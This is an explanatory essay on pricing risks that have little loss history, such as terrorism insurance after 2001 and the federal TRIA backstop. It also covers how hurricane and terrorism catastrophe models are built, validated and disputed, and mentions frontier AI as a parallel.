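# Catastrophe models for risks without a loss history: terrorism insurance after 2001 and what it implies for frontier AI

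## How insurance is priced, and why terrorism cover disappeared after 2001

Terrorism insurance pays for property damage, lost business income and injuries caused by a terrorist attack. In the United States, insurers provided it for decades without naming it or charging for it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the largest insured loss up to that time, and within months most insurers were trying to stop covering terrorism. When they returned, with federal support, they needed a price for a risk that had almost no record of past losses. Specialist firms offered one by adapting the catastrophe models they had built for hurricanes and earthquakes. A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible events to estimate how often large losses occur and how big they are, instead of averaging past claims.

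Insurers face a similar problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because large losses from it are easier to describe than to count. The terrorism models are therefore a useful precedent. Judging them requires knowing something about how insurers set prices and why terrorism was so hard to price.

### What a premium contains

An insurance premium is the expected loss plus a loading. To calculate the expected loss, the insurer multiplies the probability of each possible loss in a year by its size and adds up the results. The loading is what the insurer adds for expenses, capital and uncertainty. If a warehouse has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a fire that would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and a premium of $14,000 includes a loading of $4,000.

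Capital affects the price of insurance because an insurer has to hold money for years with worse-than-average losses, and its investors want a return on that money. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* describes a competitive market in which insurers charge extra when they think losses on different policies could occur together.

For ordinary risks, insurers estimate the expected loss from past claims. A car insurer with records of thousands of accidents can work out the average cost of insuring drivers of each age. This works because of the law of large numbers. Suppose each of *n* drivers has an independent chance *p* of making a claim in a year, and all claims are the same size. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its expected value, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). With a 5% chance of a claim, that is 44% for 100 drivers and 1.4% for 100,000. An insurer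 with 100,000 drivers can therefore use last year's total as a good guide to next year's, and needs little capital to cover unexpectedly high claims.

The same arithmetic works poorly for rare events. Suppose a country has suffered one very large attack in thirty years, and such attacks occur at random at a constant rate. The standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one attack in 1,200 years to about one in five. If an attack costs $40 billion, the expected loss is between roughly $34 million and $7.4 billion a year. No insurer can set a price from a range that wide, and even that range assumes that attackers never change their behavior.

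### The four principles of insurability

Insurance textbooks give four conditions that a risk should meet before an insurer can cover it comfortably. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sets them out:

- There are many similar exposures, so that past losses predict future ones.
- The loss is definite, and the insurer can put a dollar value on it.
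- The loss happens by chance.
- The loss does not strike a large share of the insurer's policyholders at once.

GAO applied these conditions to attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (NBCR) weapons and found that such attacks meet few or none of them. Conventional attacks, such as truck bombs, come somewhat closer to meeting them.

Conventional terrorism clearly fails the condition of having many similar exposures, because large attacks on US soil have been few and unlike one another. It mostly meets the condition that losses be measurable, since an adjuster can value a bombed building much as he would a burned one. The measurement problems GAO found come from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks, which can cause illnesses such as cancer that appear years later, or leave an office that nobody will enter, as after an anthrax release.

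For the chance condition, the small number of terrorists and their ability to adapt are a bigger problem than their intent. Insurers cover other deliberate acts, such as burglary and arson. Thousands of burglars acting separately produce a fairly steady number of burglaries, but terrorist attacks come from a handful of organized groups and their number is not steady. GAO also concluded that even a long history of attacks would not necessarily indicate future ones, because attackers adjust their strategies.

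Terrorism risk is also highly concentrated, and this may be the main obstacle to insuring it. Most of the academic experts whom GAO interviewed thought the size of the potential loss, rather than the lack of data, made insurers reluctant to cover NBCR attacks. Several noted that insurers were leaving Florida even though hurricanes are far more predictable than terrorism. By contrast, insurers have covered commercial satellites despite a very limited record of losses. The possible loss from a satellite is measurable, and insurers can use existing documents to assess the safeguards. Loss history alone therefore does not determine whether insurers will cover a risk, and GAO's experts described insurability as a continuum.

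### Cover without a price

Before 2001 insurers did not treat terrorism as a problem, because of the form their policies took. Early property insurance covered only the causes of loss that the contract named. Kunreuther and Pauly write that insurers moved in the 1930s to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause except those the contract excludes. Buyers and mortgage lenders wanted this certainty. The standard exclusions included war, flood and earthquake but not terrorism, so insurers covered terrorism by default.

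US insurers had some warning before 2001. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center killed six people and cost insurers $725 million, and the Oklahoma City bombing followed in 1995. Abroad, private insurers had stopped covering terrorism in South Africa in 1976 and in Northern Ireland in 1977, and Britain set up Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurance pool, in 1993 after large bombs in London. US insurers still did not charge for the risk. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2007), in *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Terrorism Risk Financing Solutions*, attribute this mainly to past terrorism losses having been small and largely unconnected with one another.

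Kunreuther and Pauly ask why insurers charged almost nothing for terrorism cover. A fully rational insurer that could not name every possible cause of loss might still have charged something for the unnamed ones, and more if it suspected that one of them could hit many policies together. Kunreuther and Pauly favor another explanation, that insurers treat an event's probability as zero once it falls below some threshold. This fits what happened better, since insurers set aside no reserves for a large terrorism loss and then reversed themselves completely once one occurred. The evidence is indirect, though. The two explanations imply different profits for insurers, but Kunreuther and Pauly knew of no study that had tested this.

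### The loss and the withdrawal

Estimates of the insured loss from the attacks vary with when they were made and which year's dollars they use. Hillman (2002), a GAO director, used a figure of about $50 billion in *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony to a House subcommittee five months after the attacks. Kunreuther and Pauly later put the loss at about $40 billion, half of the total damage. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan gave $37 billion in 2007 prices, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) gives roughly $60 billion in current dollars.

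The spread of the loss across kinds of insurance was as unusual as its size. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an early breakdown of $11 billion for business interruption, $10 billion for liability other than aviation, $3.5 billion for aviation liability, $3.5 billion for property at the World Trade Center, $2.7 billion for life insurance and $2 billion for workers' compensation. An insurer that had diversified by selling several of these kinds of insurance faced claims on all of them at once. Insurers use the term accumulation for the total they could lose from one event because many of their policies are exposed to the same cause.

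Nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared the losses, and reinsurers, the companies that sell insurance to insurers, paid about two-thirds. Reinsurers were also the first to withdraw terrorism cover, because no regulator has to approve the terms of their contracts and a large share of those contracts expired at the start of January 2002. Hillman reported that little of the reinsurance offered after that date covered terrorism, and that any that did was very expensive.

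Insurers could not drop terrorism cover as quickly as reinsurers. Their policies came up for renewal throughout the year, and most states had to approve changes in coverage, at least when they insured companies that posed a low or medium risk. For a time, insurers still covered terrorism under existing policies, with much less reinsurance. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism. By 22 February 2002, 45 states had agreed. The other five made up more than 35% of the US commercial insurance market.

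Under the exclusion, an insurer would pay nothing once losses from an attack reached $25 million or serious casualties reached 50. But insurers could not exclude terrorism risk entirely. Nearly all states require workers' compensation insurers to cover injuries at work whatever the cause. About 30 states also required insurers to pay for fire damage whatever started the fire, so they would have had to cover a fire caused by an explosion even if the explosion itself was excluded.

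Some large property owners went without cover because they could not find or afford it. Lenders hesitated, and owners and developers told GAO they had delayed or canceled projects. GAO could not verify each case, and Hillman thought the effect on the economy as a whole was still unclear.

Insurers said they withdrew because they could estimate neither the frequency nor the size of future attacks. They had been equally unable to do so in August 2001, when they covered terrorism at no charge. After the September 11 attacks, they took the risk seriously, and reinsurers had less capital. Because both changes happened at once, we cannot tell from this episode how many insurers would have kept offering cover if they had had a good estimate.

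### The federal backstop

Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), under which the government shares insurers' largest terrorism losses. Congress intended the program to last three years, while the industry gathered data and built the capacity to cover terrorism without government help. The program applies to commercial property and casualty insurance, including workers' compensation, but not to life, health or homeowners' policies.

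The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may turn it down. It does not fix the price.

After an attack, insurers first pay claims as their policies require. The federal government reimburses them only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism and the industry's terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Certification requires more than $5 million in insured losses. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the eligible lines, and the Treasury pays 80% of the loss above that. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and a $700 million terrorism loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

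Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. The government recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial premiums, which policyholders pay whether or not they bought terrorism cover. The surcharge must raise 140% of the gap between the losses insurers bore themselves and the aggregate retention amount, which for 2025 was about $53.3 billion or the total insured loss, whichever was smaller. If an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses, and the Treasury pays $15 billion and insurers $25 billion, the retention amount is $40 billion, the gap is $15 billion, and the surcharge must raise $21 billion. For any attack with insured losses below $53.3 billion, policyholders therefore eventually repay everything the government spent and 40% more. Taxpayers bear a lasting cost only for larger attacks, and the Treasury Secretary may choose to recover the rest of that spending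 through a further surcharge of up to 3%.

Congress has moved more of the risk back to insurers over the years. Under the original act, the government paid 90% of losses above a deductible that began at 7% of premiums in 2003, and only attacks on behalf of foreign persons or interests were covered. A 2007 extension added domestic terrorism. The program lapsed for 12 days in January 2015 before Congress renewed it on tighter terms, and in 2019 Congress extended it to the end of 2027. No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack, so the program has never paid out.

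Congress is close to renewing the program again. The House passed a bill in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The committee version would extend the program to 2034 and, from 2029, raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million. The Senate passed a different bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It would also extend the program to 2034, and its sponsor introduced it as a seven-year extension with no other changes. The House majority leader has scheduled the Senate bill for Tuesday 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*). The bill was not law as of 5 December 2026, but it will go to the president if the House passes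 it unamended.

### Three things a credible model could change

If insurers trusted a catastrophe model, it could affect this market in three ways, and it could succeed in one without succeeding in the others.

Kunreuther and Pauly cite earlier research in which insurers sometimes declined to offer cover when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, meaning that the data could not determine it. A trusted estimate would remove that reason for refusing, so it could change whether insurers offer cover at all. It would not supply capital, which was also short in 2002. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan also describe a theoretical result by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden in which insurers each refuse a catastrophic risk that they could have covered together, because none wants to take it on without the others. The availability of cover does not prove that anyone trusts a model. US insurers covered terrorism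 before 2001 without one, and since 2002 they have offered it because the law requires them to.

A credible model could also change the average premium for the risk. Actuaries in the same earlier research recommended considerably higher premiums when a probability was ambiguous, so a model could reduce that extra loading even if it left the expected loss unchanged. It could just as easily raise prices, since terrorism cover cost close to nothing in 2000 and almost any serious estimate would have been higher. Premiums under TRIA don't show the price of the whole risk, because they cover only the share of the loss that insurers keep, and insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal share.

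Finally, it could change price differences, the gap between what safer and riskier buyers pay. A building's expected yearly loss is λ × *q* × *L*, where λ is the number of attacks a year in the whole country, *q* is the chance that a given attack hits this building, and *L* is the damage if it does. If a model's λ is ten times too high, every building's expected loss is ten times too high, but a tower that should cost five times as much to insure as a warehouse still does. A model could therefore rank buyers well even if it were nearly useless for setting the overall price level. An insurer that knew λ exactly but nothing about *q* or *L* could justify only charging everyone the same amount.

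Price differences would also give buyers a reason to become safer. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan make risk-based premiums the first of their principles for any insurance program, because such premiums signal the hazard to buyers and encourage them to reduce it. They also point out that this incentive would not have prevented the attack on the World Trade Center. The hijackers had passed through security at Boston's Logan airport, and the towers' tenants could not have stopped the planes by spending more on their own protection.

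## How natural-catastrophe models work and how they came to be accepted

Insurers faced rare, very large losses from hurricanes and earthquakes long before 2001. A catastrophe model estimates such losses in parts: how often events occur, how intense they are at each location, how much damage they cause, and how much of that damage insurers pay for. Modelers estimate each part from separate evidence, so they don't need a long record of claims. Few insurers used the models until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Most use them now, though they still disagree about how often the worst storms occur.

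### Why past claims mislead

In the mid-1980s the insurer Commercial Union asked one of its employees, Karen Clark, to work out how much it could lose in a hurricane. Underwriters then relied on rules of thumb, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark, Model Citizen* (2012). In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986), Clark proposed a computer simulation instead, and today's models follow its outline.

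Clark objected to claims data partly because there is too little of it, and partly because the country has changed since the older claims were made. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused $364 million in losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. By 1985 some researchers thought an earthquake of the same size could cause more than $30 billion of damage, because the area had many more people and buildings. Adjusting the 1906 loss only for inflation would have given less than a sixth of that estimate.

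A period with few losses can mislead insurers just as badly. *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling* (Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade, 2008) compares earthquake premiums with claims in California from 1970 to 1994. Excluding the Northridge earthquake of January 1994, claims came to 26% of premiums, so an insurer looking at its records in 1993 would have concluded that it was charging almost four times what it needed to cover claims. Northridge raised claims for the whole period to 207% of premiums.

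### The parts of the model

A model begins with an event catalogue, which is a list of simulated events with an annual rate for each. Clark built hers by simulating 2,000 years of hurricanes, so each storm has in effect a rate of 1 in 2,000 per year. She based the number of storms in each simulated year on US government weather records for 1900 to 1985, which show 113 hurricanes making landfall in 86 years, or an average of 1.3 a year. Chance alone gives that average a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. In proportion to the rate, this is far narrower than the interval for a rate estimated from a single attack in thirty years.

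The records were thinner for any one place. No hurricane had struck several stretches of coast in 86 years. To allow for hurricanes there, Clark divided the coast from Texas to Maine into segments 50 nautical miles long and replaced each segment's count with a weighted average of the counts for 11 neighboring segments. She described each storm's severity by the air pressure at its center, the distance from the center to the strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction. To estimate how pressure varies along the coast, she pooled storms over stretches of 400 nautical miles, and even then one stretch had only seven. Expert judgment was part of hurricane modeling from the start, since meteorologists set the upper and lower limits for the simulated values, "somewhat subjectively" in Clark's words.

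The next part calculates local intensity, which for a hurricane is the wind speed at each insured property. This calculation relies largely on physics. The square of a hurricane's maximum wind speed is proportional to the difference in pressure between its center and its surroundings, so the model can calculate that speed from a simulated pressure. Clark's program then reduced the wind speed in each zip code according to its distance from the band of strongest winds and the hours since landfall. This let the program estimate the wind even in a town that no recorded hurricane had hit.

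The damage part of the model estimates what share of a building's value a given wind speed would destroy, depending on the building's construction type and age. Clark took this relationship from engineering studies. Earthquake modelers had less evidence. Grossi and her coauthors describe a 1985 project in which 71 earthquake engineers gave low, best and high estimates of the damage to 78 types of structure at each level of shaking. The first commercial earthquake models used these estimates, and modelers later corrected their damage figures using the many claims from the Northridge earthquake.

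The model then applies policy terms. Suppose a storm destroys 10% of the value of a $400,000 house whose owner has an $8,000 deductible. The damage is $40,000 and the insurer pays $32,000. If a weaker storm does 2% damage, the owner bears the whole $8,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Because the insurer's payment is not proportional to the damage, the model has to apply the terms to each building before adding up the losses.

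Adding up the payments gives the insured loss. For event *i* it is

*L*ᵢ = Σ *T*ᵦ(*V*ᵦ × *D*ᵦ(*w*ᵢᵦ)),

where the sum runs over all insured buildings *b*, *w*ᵢᵦ is the wind at the building, *D*ᵦ the share of its value that this wind destroys, *V*ᵦ its value, and *T*ᵦ the rule that turns damage into a payment under its policy.

This structure lets a model work even when the claims history is short. Weather agencies had recorded more than a hundred landfalls, including storms that crossed coasts where almost nobody then lived. Engineers can study how a roof fails without waiting for an insured disaster, and a single storm produces claims on thousands of separate buildings. The insurer supplies current addresses and property values, so the model can apply past storms to the buildings that exist now. The model also relies on Clark's assumption that the statistics of storm frequency and severity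 stay constant over time, which later caused a long dispute.

### From a list of events to a price

Take a catalogue with only three events:

| Event | Annual rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Annual rate of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | $10 billion | $100 million | 0.015 | about 67 years |
| B | 0.004 | $25 billion | $100 million | 0.005 | 200 years |
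| C | 0.001 | $60 billion | $60 million | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The average annual loss is the expected loss per year. It equals each event's annual rate times its loss, added up over all events. Here it is $100 million + $100 million + $60 million = $260 million.

The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a year reach or exceed a given amount. All three events cost at least $10 billion, so the exceedance probability for that amount is the sum of their rates, 0.015. (Strictly, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − e^(−0.015), or 0.0149, but the difference hardly matters at rates this low.) Only B and C cost at least $25 billion, which gives 0.005. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability, so it is 200 years for a loss of at least $25 billion. A 200-year loss can happen in any year, and the chance of at least one within thirty years is about 14%.

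A real catalogue has thousands of events, and plotting the exceedance probability for each size of loss gives a curve. In Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022), Clark put the 100-year hurricane loss for the United States at about $150 billion and the 10-year loss at $40 billion.

Losses vary widely from year to year. If the events occur independently, the variance of the yearly loss is the sum of each event's rate times the square of its loss. In billions of dollars, that is 0.01 × 10² + 0.004 × 25² + 0.001 × 60² = 7.1, so the standard deviation is about $2.7 billion. This is about ten times the average annual loss, compared with 1.4% of the average for the insurer with 100,000 drivers. Event C contributes less than a quarter of the average annual loss but about half of the variance, and its rate is also the hardest to estimate.

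Such a large standard deviation raises the loading. An insurer that charged $260 million a year for this risk would break even in the very long run. In about 98.5% of years it would pay nothing, and in the others at least $10 billion, or 38 years of premiums. It would need about $25 billion on hand to be sure of paying for event B. If its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the loading for capital alone would be $1.25 billion a year, nearly five times the expected loss. Insurers can reduce this charge by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in Japan, but they cannot remove it. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) concluded that catastrophes place special demands on an insurer's capital.

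In Florida, the insurer Northern Capital paid as much as 40 cents for each dollar of reinsurance on which the expected yearly loss was at most 4 cents, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John* (2011), a collection of articles by a Sarasota Herald-Tribune reporter. Capital costs probably do not explain the whole gap, because reinsurers had also held back cover after the 2005 hurricanes to raise prices.

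Insurers can also use a model to set different prices for different locations. Clark's 1986 paper divided Louisiana into eight zones and calculated the expected hurricane loss for a hypothetical insurer in each. The loss ranged from about 5 cents per $100 of insured property in the safest zone to 28 cents in the most exposed. She warned that after several years without a storm, competition could push the charge for hurricanes in the risky zones to zero, and thought the model would help insurers resist this pressure.

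### How insurers came to trust the models

Others had simulated disasters before Clark. In 1968 the engineer C. Allin Cornell published the method modelers still use to calculate earthquake probabilities, and over the next few years Don Friedman at Travelers Insurance used a computer to simulate past disasters striking present-day property. Clark turned the idea into a business in 1987, when she founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR). A group at Stanford University started its main competitor, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), the following year.

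The models sold slowly. Latchman (2014), writing for AIR, recalls that insurers saw no need for computer models because they had managed for years without them. Clark told Bermuda:Re+ILS (*Karen Clark*) that she and her colleagues spent months explaining why insurers could trust the results.

This was difficult because, as her own paper shows, no record of actual losses is long enough to check a model's estimate of the 100-year loss. Clark suggested testing the model's assumptions instead, by checking whether simulated storms resemble recorded ones and whether the damage estimates match what past storms did to buildings. The second test was often impossible because insurers seldom had the necessary data. She argued that they should use the model anyway, since they were already making daily decisions that depended on the size of their possible losses, and the other ways of estimating those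 losses were worse. That is a reasonable argument for preferring a model to a rule of thumb, but it doesn't give an insurer a reason to believe any particular estimate.

Hurricane Andrew was much more persuasive. About four hours after it hit southern Florida in August 1992, AIR faxed insurers an estimate that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, according to Carrier Management (2017). Some insurers accused the firm of scaremongering. The final insured losses were about $15.5 billion.

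Losses on that scale ruined companies that had thought themselves safe. Grossi and her coauthors count nine insurers that became insolvent, while Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) puts the number at twelve and their unpaid claims at $400 million. The country's largest home insurer, State Farm Fire & Casualty, lost $4 billion and survived only because its parent company gave it new capital. The price of catastrophe reinsurance rose by as much as 100%.

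AIR's success tested only some parts of its model. The National Hurricane Center had already reported Andrew's position and strength, so AIR needed only to estimate the wind at each place, the damage, and how much of the damage was insured. The result was a scenario loss estimate, which gives the loss from one specified event without its probability. That estimate could have been exactly right even if the model's annual rate for such storms had been wrong by a factor of five. Insurers nevertheless began to buy the complete models and use their probabilities.

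Investors had put more than $4 billion into 12 new reinsurers by January 1994. Grossi and her coauthors, who worked at RMS, describe these reinsurers as built around catastrophe modeling. That month the Northridge earthquake struck on a fault that nobody had known about, and claims reached 28 times the previous year's earthquake premiums. Insurers had assumed that 80% of the value at risk in the Los Angeles area was commercial, but homes accounted for 60% of the insured loss. Grossi and her coauthors estimate that 10% to 12% of property insurers used catastrophe models in March 1994 and about 90% did in 2008.

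### Florida's review of hurricane models

Regulators had reason to be more cautious than insurers, because most states require insurers to justify their rates and the modeling firms wanted to keep their methods secret from competitors. Florida's insurance department rejected some models, and actuaries disagreed about them. In 1995 the legislature set up the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a separate body, to settle the matter. St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, called it the only body of its kind in the country.

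The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) explains how the commission reviews hurricane models. A modeling firm submits documents showing that its model meets each of the commission's standards. Outside specialists in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing then visit the firm, where they can examine material it will not release. State law lets the commission discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, but it must vote in public. Once the commission accepts a model, insurers may use only its unadjusted results to support their rates for homes.

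The standards fall into six groups, which cover much the same ground as the parts of the model:

- General standards cover the qualifications of the people who built the model and, since 2025, any use of artificial intelligence in building it.
- Meteorological standards compare simulated storms with the historical record. Reviewers check landfall counts for each category of hurricane and compare modeled winds with those observed in four named storms, from Charley in 2004 to Michael in 2018.
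- Statistical standards deal with how well the model fits the data, how sensitive it is to its inputs, and whether it can reproduce known losses.
- Vulnerability standards deal with damage to buildings and their contents, and with the effect of protective features.
- Actuarial standards deal with deductibles, policy limits and loss costs, the part of a rate that covers expected claims.
- Computing standards deal with the software and its documentation.

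Models from six firms or institutions passed under the 2023 standards. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and notes that accuracy cannot mean exact agreement with known facts. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results on repeated use, without known bias. Acceptance is a limited assurance, because two models can meet both definitions and still produce quite different premiums.

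The review also depends on having people to carry it out. In November 2025 five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems, though the outside specialists still covered these fields.

### Where the models disagree

Vendors work from the same short storm record but fill its gaps differently. Selzer (2004) compared their Florida filings and found that AIR's model had more category 1 and 2 hurricanes in the southeast of the state than its two main rivals' models. One of St. John's articles cites a 2009 Florida State University study in which the choice of model could double an insurer's estimated hurricane losses.

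Insurers can exploit differences between models. State Farm changed models while asking for a rate increase in Florida, and St. John found that the new model's estimate of statewide losses was 18% higher than the old one's. The company said it always used several models and had chosen the new one to support its evidence on storm-resistant homes.

Estimates for single storms can also be far off. United Property & Casualty told Florida regulators that its model, run after the storms, estimated twice the actual cost of Hurricane Charley and three times that of Hurricane Jeanne, though it came close for Frances and Katrina. Another insurer's model underestimated the cost of four storms out of five, by as much as 60%. Clark had warned in 1986 that no model would match each storm, because its purpose is to estimate averages over many years. That is a sound defense when errors are scattered, but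 a weaker one when an insurer's model nearly always errs in the same direction.

Some errors come from the data insurers enter. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, AIR found that insurers had entered values for commercial buildings that were off by as much as 90%, and RMS found that they had recorded floating casinos in Mississippi as concrete buildings on land. The models also omitted some losses, such as mold in houses that stood under water after the New Orleans levees failed.

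### The near-term hurricane rates of 2006

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, and many in the industry blamed the models. Cleary (2006), in slides for the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, summed up the reaction as "Throw out the models." Atlantic hurricane activity had been unusually high since 1995, and some reinsurers thought a century-long average understated the current danger.

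In October 2005 RMS invited four hurricane scientists to a meeting in Bermuda and asked how many storms they expected in the next five years. This was an expert elicitation, a procedure for turning specialists' judgments into probabilities, which terrorism modelers were already using because they lacked data. The four gave different answers, all above the historical average. RMS took the mean, which raised its estimate of major hurricanes (category 3 or above) striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

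RMS announced in March 2006 that modeled yearly hurricane losses would rise by an average of 40% along the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% farther north, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). RMS said the scientists disagreed about why hurricane activity had increased but were unanimous that the chance of landfall was above its long-term average. AIR and EQECAT, the third large vendor, introduced their own near-term rates that year, though AIR told clients it considered only its long-term model credible.

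The effect on the market was large. The rating agency A.M. Best decided to test insurers' finances against the new rates, and St. John calculated that the industry would need another $82 billion to pass. Reinsurers and insurers began raising their prices and loss estimates months before RMS released the finished model.

RMS submitted the model to Florida's commission but withdrew it after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. In their draft report, the reviewers said the new rates failed tests of credibility and bias, and they questioned how RMS had picked its experts and why it had invited so few.

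St. John reports that the new rates implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States from 2006 to 2010, and that four occurred, none of them in Florida. Clark, who had left AIR and started a competing firm, compared actual insured losses with those the rates implied. Her figures, reported by Artemis, add each vendor's announced increase to an assumed long-term average of $10 billion a year. Actual losses over the five years were $15.2 billion, compared with $67.2 billion implied by RMS's rates, $68.2 billion by EQECAT's and $60.4 billion by AIR's.

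These totals are weaker evidence against the near-term rates than they look, because losses also fell far below the $50 billion that the long-term average implied. A few severe storms make up most of that average, so most five-year periods without one will fall below it. The number of landfalls is a better test. An earlier review, Clark (2009), put the long-term average at 1.7 a year, or 8.5 over five years. If storms strike independently, the chance of four or fewer is about 7% at that rate and about 1.5% at a rate that implies 11. The low count was therefore unlikely at either rate but more likely at the long-term one, which is evidence against RMS's number but not proof. RMS replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its models estimate average rates and do not predict the number of landfalls in a given five years. That is a fair statistical point, but it also means that almost no outcome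 within five years could have shown a five-year rate to be wrong.

The way RMS obtained the number is a more serious problem. According to St. John, all four scientists were among those who thought hurricane activity was rising, and one of them, James Elsner of Florida State University, told her that they had been "just winging it." Elsner had wanted to discuss where storms would go, because his research suggested a shift toward the Carolinas. The facilitator said there was no time, and RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. That choice affected price differences between states as well as the overall price level. Another participant, Thomas Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again. RMS told The Royal Gazette that it understood Elsner felt press coverage of the model had exaggerated his concerns.

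In 2008 RMS tried a more formal method. A statistician who specialized in expert judgment asked seven scientists to divide 30 chips each among 39 climate models, according to how much they trusted each model. The weighted result was 0.80 major landfalls a year. One of the seven, Roger Pielke of the University of Colorado, later assigned the weights with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. His test suggests that the narrow set of models RMS gave the experts largely determined the result, and that the experts' weights made little difference.

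Insurers were also selective about which revisions they trusted. A reinsurance broker told St. John that many quickly adopted the near-term rates when these raised loss estimates but disregarded the 2008 reduction. Reinsurers that distrusted the models later began multiplying the modeled losses by crude factors of their own, according to Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022).

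Florida's commission now lets modelers depart from the historical record. Its 2025 standards allow a firm to adjust its storm set for climate change if it justifies the adjustment from current scientific literature and shows its landfall rates for each stretch of coast with and without it. RMS's 2006 rates would have had trouble meeting these conditions.

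## Estimating how often attacks will happen

Every event in a catastrophe model's catalogue needs an annual rate. For hurricanes, Clark could start from 113 landfalls in 86 years. After September 2001, terrorism modelers had only one enormous loss and a few much smaller ones. Even that record might be a poor guide to the future, because the government was now pursuing the group behind the largest loss. The modelers began by asking former intelligence and police officials for estimates. Later, RMS began counting plots, including those the authorities had stopped, while academic researchers extrapolated from the thousands of smaller attacks around the world.

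### RMS's yearly attack probability

RMS developed its terrorism model in 2002. The fullest public description of how it set the frequency comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization: LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, list four judgments that RMS combined:

- how likely terrorists are to attack at all in the coming year
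- how likely they are to strike several targets in a coordinated way instead of one
- how likely further attacks are later in the same year
- how likely an attempt is to succeed

As an invented example, suppose the experts put the chance of an attempt at 30% a year, the chance that a second attempt follows at 20%, and the chance that each attempt succeeds at 25%. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.3 × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.09 a year, or about one in 11 years. Because the model multiplies the judgments, their errors multiply too. If the experts set both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success 50% too high, the rate will be 2.25 times what it should be. The model then divides this rate among cities, targets and weapons, using further judgments about what attackers prefer.

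RMS obtained the probabilities by expert elicitation, at conferences it held twice a year to keep the estimates current. The experts could use histories of past attacks and looser signs of intent, such as how often Arabic media mentioned particular American cities and targets.

The model came with three versions of the threat, which RMS called outlooks. The standard outlook was RMS's best assessment, and it put the probability of an Al Qaeda attack below the group's long-term worldwide average, with medium-sized attacks the most common and a small chance of an NBCR attack. The reduced outlook took an optimistic view of the same intelligence, in which the chance of an Al Qaeda NBCR attack was negligible and other foreign groups were inactive. The increased outlook took a pessimistic view, in which Al Qaeda attacked about as often as its long-term average and had a significant chance of using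 NBCR weapons. An insurer can compare the outlooks to see how much its modeled losses depend on how it interprets the intelligence, but their definitions do not give the probability that the true rate lies between the reduced and increased outlooks.

### What the frequency does to the expected loss

LaTourrette and Willis used the RMS model to evaluate a proposed federal rule requiring travel documents at US land borders. They wanted to know how much terrorism the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost of $360 million a year. RMS helped with the work and sponsored the RAND center that carried it out.

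Under the standard outlook, the model gave an average annual loss of $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption, and 8,800 casualties a year, including 450 deaths. Including a monetary value for the casualties raised the total to between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year. The lower total is based on $3 million per death and the higher on $6 million, and the two also use different values for injuries. Both assume the same frequency of attacks, so the range comes entirely from how deaths and injuries are valued.

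On the standard estimate, the border rule would pay for itself if it reduced terrorism losses by 7–13%. To allow for doubt about the threat and its consequences, LaTourrette and Willis of RAND also halved and doubled that estimate. Halving it gave $1.4–2.6 billion and raised the required reduction to 14–26%. Doubling it gave $5.5–10 billion and lowered the required reduction to 3.5–6.6%. They thought the overall uncertainty difficult to characterize, and they chose the factor of two themselves rather than deriving it from the outlooks or from disagreement among RMS's experts.

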